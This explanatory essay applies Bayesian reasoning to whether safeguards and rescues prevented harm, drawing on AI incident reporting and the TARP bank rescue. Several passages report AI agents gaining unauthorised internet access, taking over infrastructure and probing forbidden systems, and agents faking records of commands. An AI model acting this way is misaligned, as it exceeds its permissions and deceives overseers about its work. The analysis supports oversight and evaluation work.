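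A calculation is harder to sway. Suppose that in a sound system, trouble reaches the last barrier in 1 per cent of years, and the barrier then holds 99 per cent of the time. In a weak system, trouble gets that far in 20 per cent of years, and the barrier holds half the time. The chance of a near miss in any year is:

$$\text{sound: } 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 1\%, \qquad \text{weak: } 0.2 \times 0.5 = 10\%$$

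A near miss therefore favours the weak system by about 10 to 1. Someone who considered only that the last barrier held would have favoured the sound system by 2 to 1.

A reasonable rule is to count a near miss as evidence against every barrier that failed, and as evidence for a barrier only if someone can show that it stopped the event and would probably do so again. If nobody can say what stopped the event, the outcome counts as luck.

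By this rule, the July attack is modest evidence for Hugging Face's detection and strong evidence against OpenAI's research environment at the time. The attack was also less unusual than OpenAI suggests. According to its own timeline, agents got unauthorised internet access in May, took over Artifactory in June and broke into more of the company's infrastructure on 19 July. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the research environment, so this judgement may not apply to the current setup.

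### Why more reports can mean fewer incidents

The number of reported incidents depends on how hard people look and how much they disclose:

$$\text{reports} = \text{incidents} \times \text{share detected} \times \text{share disclosed}$$

Suppose a company discloses every incident it detects. In one year it has 100 incidents and detects 20 per cent of them. The next year it has 60 and detects 70 per cent. Its reports rise from 20 to 42 although incidents fell by 40 per cent. A regulator who punished the company for the rise would discourage it from looking for incidents.

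Running the same detector over old and new logs removes much of this bias. After the July attack, OpenAI used its latest detection methods to search records from earlier training and found that attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure had increased during one training run. The detector was the same throughout, so better detection can't explain the increase unless the behaviour had become easier to spot.

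Two detectors can also be used to estimate roughly how many incidents both miss. If one finds 40 incidents, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the first has caught 12 of the second's 30, or 40 per cent. If it caught 40 per cent of all incidents, there were about 100, and both detectors missed about 42. As with barriers, the detectors have to be independent. If both miss the same subtle incidents, the estimate will be too low. Subtle cases are a real concern. METR found 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the record of a command, but METR also knew of others that its search had missed.

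### What AI companies have to report

Pilots in the United States can confidentially report their own near misses to a system that NASA has run since 1976, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. AI has no comparable system. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on news stories, so it rarely includes events that stay inside a laboratory.

Existing laws mostly require AI developers to report incidents only after harm has occurred. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by their consequences, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but three of the four kinds it lists involve actual harm. The fourth covers a model that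 deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A company could therefore have many near misses that it doesn't have to report.

Companies that voluntarily disclose an incident tend to do so after something worse has happened. OpenAI's staff knew in early July that agents had taken over Artifactory, but the public learned of it only after the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder reports that METR, which has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, wants developers to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

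Even the July investigation was less independent than an air-crash inquiry. OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information, and METR could answer only the seven questions the two had agreed on. METR stands by its conclusions, but says that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its judgement calls about drafting and redaction.

The redactions also withheld some of the figures on how many agents OpenAI had launched, so METR could say only that there were tens of thousands. To turn near misses into a rate, as the nuclear regulator does, an evaluator needs the number of runs, how long they lasted and which safeguards were on. A useful reporting rule would require those figures every quarter, including quarters when nothing went wrong.

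## Weighing the evidence and reporting a verdict

An evaluator can use Bayes' rule, applied earlier to a quiet year, to combine the results of removal tests, group comparisons and near-miss counts into one verdict. The evaluator asks how likely each finding would be if the safeguard was not needed, if it worked, and if it failed but luck prevented the disaster, then uses the answers to update the probability of each explanation. Finally, the evaluator varies the doubtful inputs to see whether the verdict changes.

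The likelihoods are judgements, so the evaluator should write them down before seeing the results. Once a filter has passed a test, it is easy to believe that a useless filter could never have passed. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, and an evaluator who can't say how likely a finding was may still be able to say that it was about four times as likely if the danger was real as if it wasn't.

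### A misuse filter from start to finish

Suppose a developer spends a year blocking requests for help with cyberattacks on hospitals, and nobody uses its model to shut down a hospital network. As in the earlier example, the evaluator now puts "not needed" at 54 per cent, "worked" at 27 and "luck" at 19. These figures already account for the year without such an attack, so the evaluator must not count it again.

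News then arrives that criminals abroad have shut down hospitals with help from a comparable model that has no filter. If the danger is real, such attacks were quite likely, say 0.8. If it isn't, they were still possible, say 0.2, because criminals may have used a model even if they could have managed without one. The developer's filter has little influence on what people do with another company's model, so the probability of the attacks is 0.8 under both "worked" and "luck".

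Next the developer runs a removal test, and the copy without the filter gives testers far more usable help than the copy with it. The evaluator puts the probability of this result at 0.9 if the filter works, 0.3 if it fails in real use, and 0.6 if the danger isn't real. A filter that fails in real use could still pass this test if real attackers word their requests in ways the testers didn't think of. If the danger isn't real, the filter may be blocking answers that look harmful but wouldn't have enabled an attack.

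| Explanation | Start | Likelihood of attacks elsewhere | After attacks | Likelihood of test result | After test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not needed | 54% | 0.2 | 23% | 0.6 | 21% |
| Worked | 27% | 0.8 | 45% | 0.9 | 64% |
| Luck | 19% | 0.8 | 32% | 0.3 | 15% |

The products for the attacks are 0.108, 0.216 and 0.152, which add up to 0.476. Dividing 0.216 by 0.476 gives the 45 per cent for "worked".

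The attacks abroad cut the odds of "not needed" to a quarter, but they didn't help distinguish "worked" from "luck". The removal test tripled the odds of "worked" against "luck" and hardly changed "not needed". With the removal test alone, "not needed" would still be the most likely explanation, at 52 per cent. A developer that wants to show its filter was necessary therefore needs evidence from outside its own laboratory.

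### When two findings are partly the same evidence

The table treats the two findings as independent once we know which explanation is true. But suppose the developer trained its filter on the requests those criminals had made, and then used the same requests in the removal test. The filter would do well even if it failed against anything new. Write $H$ for an explanation, $A$ for the attacks and $R$ for the test result. The correct calculation is:

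$$P(A, R \mid H) = P(A \mid H) \times P(R \mid A, H)$$

The last term is the likelihood of the test result given that the attacks happened. A simple way to estimate it is to choose a probability $s$ that the test only repeats what the developer had already learned from the attacks, and so would have come out well whatever the truth. A likelihood of $L$ then becomes:

$$s + (1 - s)L$$

With $s$ at one half, the likelihoods of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.8, 0.95 and 0.65, which are much closer together.

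| Overlap, $s$ | Not needed | Worked | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 64% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 53% | 25% |
| 1 | 23% | 45% | 32% |

Nearly all the probability taken from "worked" moves to "luck", because only the removal test distinguished between the two. A new test with requests the developer has never seen would remove most of the overlap.

If the probability that the filter works is 53 per cent, and the risk of disaster is 30 per cent a year, as the earlier example assumed, the probability that the filter prevented a disaster that year is only 30 per cent of 53 per cent, or about 16 per cent. The next table shows the results of the whole calculation, including the quiet year, for different assumed risks, with $s$ at one half.

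| Yearly risk if the danger is real and the filter fails | Filter works | Filter prevented a disaster that year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 5% |
| 30% | 53% | 16% |
| 50% | 57% | 28% |

The assumed risk hardly affects the verdict on whether the filter works, but it strongly affects the verdict on whether the filter prevented anything. An evaluator with time for more research should probably spend it estimating that risk.

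### Agreement that comes from one source

Officials can also rely on the same evidence without outsiders realizing it. In November 2008 the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC all concluded that Citigroup was too important to fail. *Extraordinary Financial Assistance Provided to Citigroup, Inc* (2011), an audit by the special inspector general for TARP, found that this consensus rested "as much on gut instinct and fear of the unknown as on objective criteria". Sheila Bair, who ran the FDIC, told the auditors that the New York Fed had warned her of problems in global markets. The blog post *Little Timmy G Bares His Fangs* (2011) quotes her explanation that she didn't want to dispute the warning because the FDIC had no information of its own to verify it. Her agreement therefore added little to the New York Fed's opinion.

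SIGTARP also found no evidence that the officials were wrong. But the government rescued Citigroup, so nobody saw what its failure would have done, and the auditors would probably have found no such evidence even if the officials had been wrong. After the rescue, Citigroup's share price stabilised and insuring its debt became cheaper. Those are good signs that the rescue restored confidence in Citigroup, but they don't show how much damage its failure would have caused elsewhere.

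The same people can also appear in several sources. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *Assessing the TARP on the Eve of Its Expiration* (2010) reports that four outside economists the panel consulted generally agreed that TARP had been necessary, though badly managed. One was Alan Blinder, who had published his simulation with Mark Zandi weeks earlier. Another was Anil Kashyap, who later took part in a survey of economists about the rescue. Someone who counts the simulation, the consultation and the survey as three separate pieces of evidence is counting Blinder and Kashyap twice.

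### When methods disagree

Suppose the removal test shows that the filter cuts harmful answers by 80 per cent, with an interval from 70 to 90. The developer also introduces the filter to its customers in stages, and successful misuse falls by only 35 per cent, with an interval from 20 to 50. The average of the two is about 58 per cent, which is outside both intervals, so neither method supports it.

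The evaluator should first check whether the methods measure the same thing. Here they probably don't, because real attackers can reword a refused request and try again, while the test sends each request only once. If so, the lower figure is the better guide to real misuse, and the evaluator should report the higher one as the filter's effect on a single attempt. If both methods do measure the same thing, at least one has an error that its interval doesn't account for. Until someone finds that error, the evaluator should report the full range from 20 to 90 per cent and name the assumption most likely to explain the gap.

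Studies of TARP disagree in a similar way. In its final report (2011), the Congressional Oversight Panel said it had found no correlation between banks' receipt of capital and new lending. Berger and Roman later compared states instead of individual banks and found slightly more lending where more banks had been rescued. Both results can be true, since one is about banks and the other about whole states. A fair summary is that the capital raised lending a little or not at all.

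### Who judged the bank rescue, and with what data

The law that created TARP also created its overseers, including the Congressional Oversight Panel and SIGTARP, so the Treasury couldn't choose its own examiners. In a final report they adopted unanimously, the Panel's five members concluded that TARP had helped avert a more severe crisis, but might have made little difference to the wider economy by itself. They thought the capital mattered less than showing that the government would not let a very large bank collapse.

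The Congressional Oversight Panel also counts that implicit guarantee among TARP's main drawbacks, because it creates moral hazard. If the panel is right on both points, the guarantee produced both the benefit and the moral hazard, and a rescue designed to create much less moral hazard might also have calmed fewer people.

Missing data and broad goals limited what anyone could conclude about the bank rescue. The Treasury gave tens of billions of dollars to the largest banks without asking them to report how they used it. It also stopped collecting lending figures from the rescued banks once the larger ones had repaid. The Treasury's goals were so broad that almost any decision could be said to serve one of them.

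Even TARP's cost was hard to judge. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate fell from $356 billion in 2009 to $25 billion in 2011. Part of the drop came from foreclosure-prevention programmes that could have cost $50 billion but hardly got started, so their failure made TARP look cheaper. At one point the government had also guaranteed or insured $4.4 trillion of assets, which cost little because no second shock came. An evaluator should ask how much of that low cost was luck, just as they should after a quiet year.

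Today's evaluators of AI companies usually have less independence, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face attack on terms agreed with OpenAI. But the figures OpenAI redacted at least existed, whereas nobody can recover data the Treasury never collected. AI evaluators can also start earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute could test Mythos 5.2 before its release, while the Panel published its first report in December 2008, after the Treasury had begun putting money into the largest banks. An AI overseer would need legal authority that doesn't depend on a company's consent, and developers would need to keep the necessary records from the start.

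Overseers can also press for better rules before the next emergency. SIGTARP wanted officials to write down objective criteria for deciding which firms threaten the whole financial system. Geithner replied that this depends too much on the nature of the shock, and that firms would "migrate around" any criteria. He has a point, since attackers also find ways around AI filters. But the rules could let officials depart from the criteria if they recorded their reasons, which an evaluator could later check.

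### Conflicts of interest on every side

Geithner, who had helped rescue Citigroup, was Treasury Secretary by the time of the audit, so he was both a witness and one of the officials SIGTARP addressed its report to. The Panel noted that nearly everyone who organised the rescue had the outlook of a banker or a banking regulator.

The Panel also had an interest, because it was judging its own usefulness. It says there is "no question" that oversight improved TARP. Its best example is the Treasury's sale of its bank warrants. In July 2009 the Panel reported that sales were recovering only 66 per cent of the warrants' estimated worth. The Treasury changed its approach, and later sales recovered 103 per cent. The Panel's criticism probably helped, but this is a before-and-after comparison, and the Panel didn't estimate in its final report what the later sales would have earned without the criticism.

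Critics also have reputations and causes to protect. An economist who proposed a different rescue has a reason to find fault with the one the government chose. A campaigner who has predicted an AI disaster may find it awkward if a filter works, and a rival company may benefit if it fails. Statements that go against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. Stiglitz criticised TARP severely, yet testified that strong government action "almost surely" helped pull the economy back from the brink.

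A conflict of interest does not make a finding false, but it can change how likely we were to hear about it. Suppose the developer runs five independent removal tests and publishes only a favourable one. A filter that fails in real use has a 0.3 chance of passing each test, but its chance of passing at least one is:

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

A working filter is almost certain to pass at least one test, so the published result favours "worked" over "luck" by only 1.2 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. In the hospital example, the probability that the filter worked would end at 48 per cent instead of 64, even if the findings did not overlap.

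The same arithmetic applies to a critic who runs five tests and publishes only a failure. One failed test favours "luck" over "worked" by 7 to 1 (0.7 against 0.1). But a working filter has a 41 per cent chance of failing at least one of five tests, which reduces the ratio to about 2.4 to 1. Evaluators should therefore ask both developers and critics how many tests they ran, who chose them and who paid.

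### What a survey of economists is worth

In March 2012 the University of Chicago's business school asked its panel of leading American economists whether the Treasury's support for banks had lowered unemployment at the end of 2010. According to *Bank Bailout and Obama Stimulus* (2012), of the 35 who gave an opinion, 11 strongly agreed that it had, 21 agreed, 3 were uncertain and none disagreed.

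Their comments, published by the Kent Clark Center, show that they didn't all have the same comparison in mind. Bengt Holmström wrote that the banking system would have collapsed without the Fed's intervention, but the question was about the Treasury. Pete Klenow thought the Fed would have bought more private assets without TARP, which would make TARP's effect smaller. Luigi Zingales objected that the question was based on the alternative Paulson had presented.

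Econlib (2012) complains that nobody on the panel called the question really difficult. Maurice Obstfeld came closest, writing that his answer would be "difficult to prove beyond a doubt". When the panel considered whether the benefits of the bailouts would exceed their costs, Ray Fair wrote that both were hard to measure.

Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, studied the panel's answers to 80 questions. They found that only 6 per cent of answers contradicted the majority, although they didn't count "uncertain" as a contradiction. Agreement was close to full where a large academic literature existed, and they found no sign that economists from the same university voted together. This makes it less likely that the result on bank bailouts reflects a few rival camps.

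However, there was still little research on TARP itself. In September 2010 the Congressional Oversight Panel had found few comprehensive studies of the government's response, and even fewer that tried to isolate TARP's effects. Some panellists relied on older evidence. Nancy Stokey cited Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's history of American money, which covers the bank failures of the 1930s. That history is good evidence that bank failures raise unemployment, but it doesn't show how likely a collapse was in October 2008.

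Economists who read the same books can also make the same mistake. If the errors of any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ opinions are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between economists' judgments is 0.2, then 35 economists provide as much evidence as between four and five independent ones, and adding more economists could never raise that number above five. Nobody has measured the correlation for this question.

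People can also agree about an outcome that nobody observed and still disagree sharply about facts they can observe. HousingWire's *Moody's Economist Banks Overcapitalized After TARP* (2009) describes a hearing at which five economists agreed that TARP had been necessary. But when Zandi said the banks now had more capital than they needed, Charles Calomiris called the idea "laughable".

Dean Baker was not on the Chicago panel and rejects its consensus. In a column for the think tank CEPR (2012), he says the government could have let the banks fail, rescued them as it did, or rescued them on condition that they limited pay, wrote down mortgages and broke themselves up. He prefers the last option. He also thinks letting them fail would have been bearable, because Argentina, whose banks shut in December 2001, recovered its lost output in about a year and a half. On that timetable, America might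 have recovered by mid-2010, before the date in the survey question.

Baker is right that the verdict depends on the alternative, but his estimate of the damage is weak. It is in effect a synthetic control with all the weight on Argentina. Argentina devalued its currency and could export to countries whose banks were still working, whereas an American collapse in 2008 would also have hurt the countries that buy American exports. The survey is decent evidence that the rescue lowered unemployment compared with doing nothing, but it doesn't show by how much or compare the rescue with Baker's conditional one.

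### A template for the verdict

A useful verdict fits on one page and uses numbers instead of words such as "probably", which mean different things to different readers. The table shows a completed verdict for the hospital filter, with invented figures for harm and costs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Between 1 January and 31 December, the filter prevented someone from using this model to shut down a hospital network. |
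| Comparison policy | The same model, released on the same day with the same training, but without the filter. |
| Probability that harm was prevented | About 16%, or 5 to 28% if the yearly risk is between 10 and 50%. The probability that the filter works is about 53%. |
| Range of harm | Most likely none this year. If the filter did prevent a shutdown, $50 million to $1 billion. |
| Costs | $4 million to run the filter, and 30,000 harmless requests blocked. |
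| Finding that would change the conclusion | The filter fails an independent removal test that uses requests the developer has never seen. |

The entry for harm gives the probability and the size separately because an average would hide the most likely result, that the filter prevented no shutdown that year. Multiplying them is still useful for deciding whether to keep the filter. At 16 per cent and $50 million, the expected benefit is $8 million, twice the running cost. Leaving aside the blocked requests, the filter costs more than it saves only near the lowest values of both ranges, where the expected benefit is 5 per cent of $50 million, or $2.5 million.

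The claim in the table covers only "this model" because criminals blocked by the filter may have switched to the unfiltered model abroad. A government that wants to protect hospitals should ask for a second verdict that covers all models.

The last entry should also include a number. With the likelihoods used above, a failed independent test would lower the probability that the filter works from 53 to about 17 per cent and raise the probability of "luck" to about 55 per cent. The developer should then replace the filter, even after a year without an attack.
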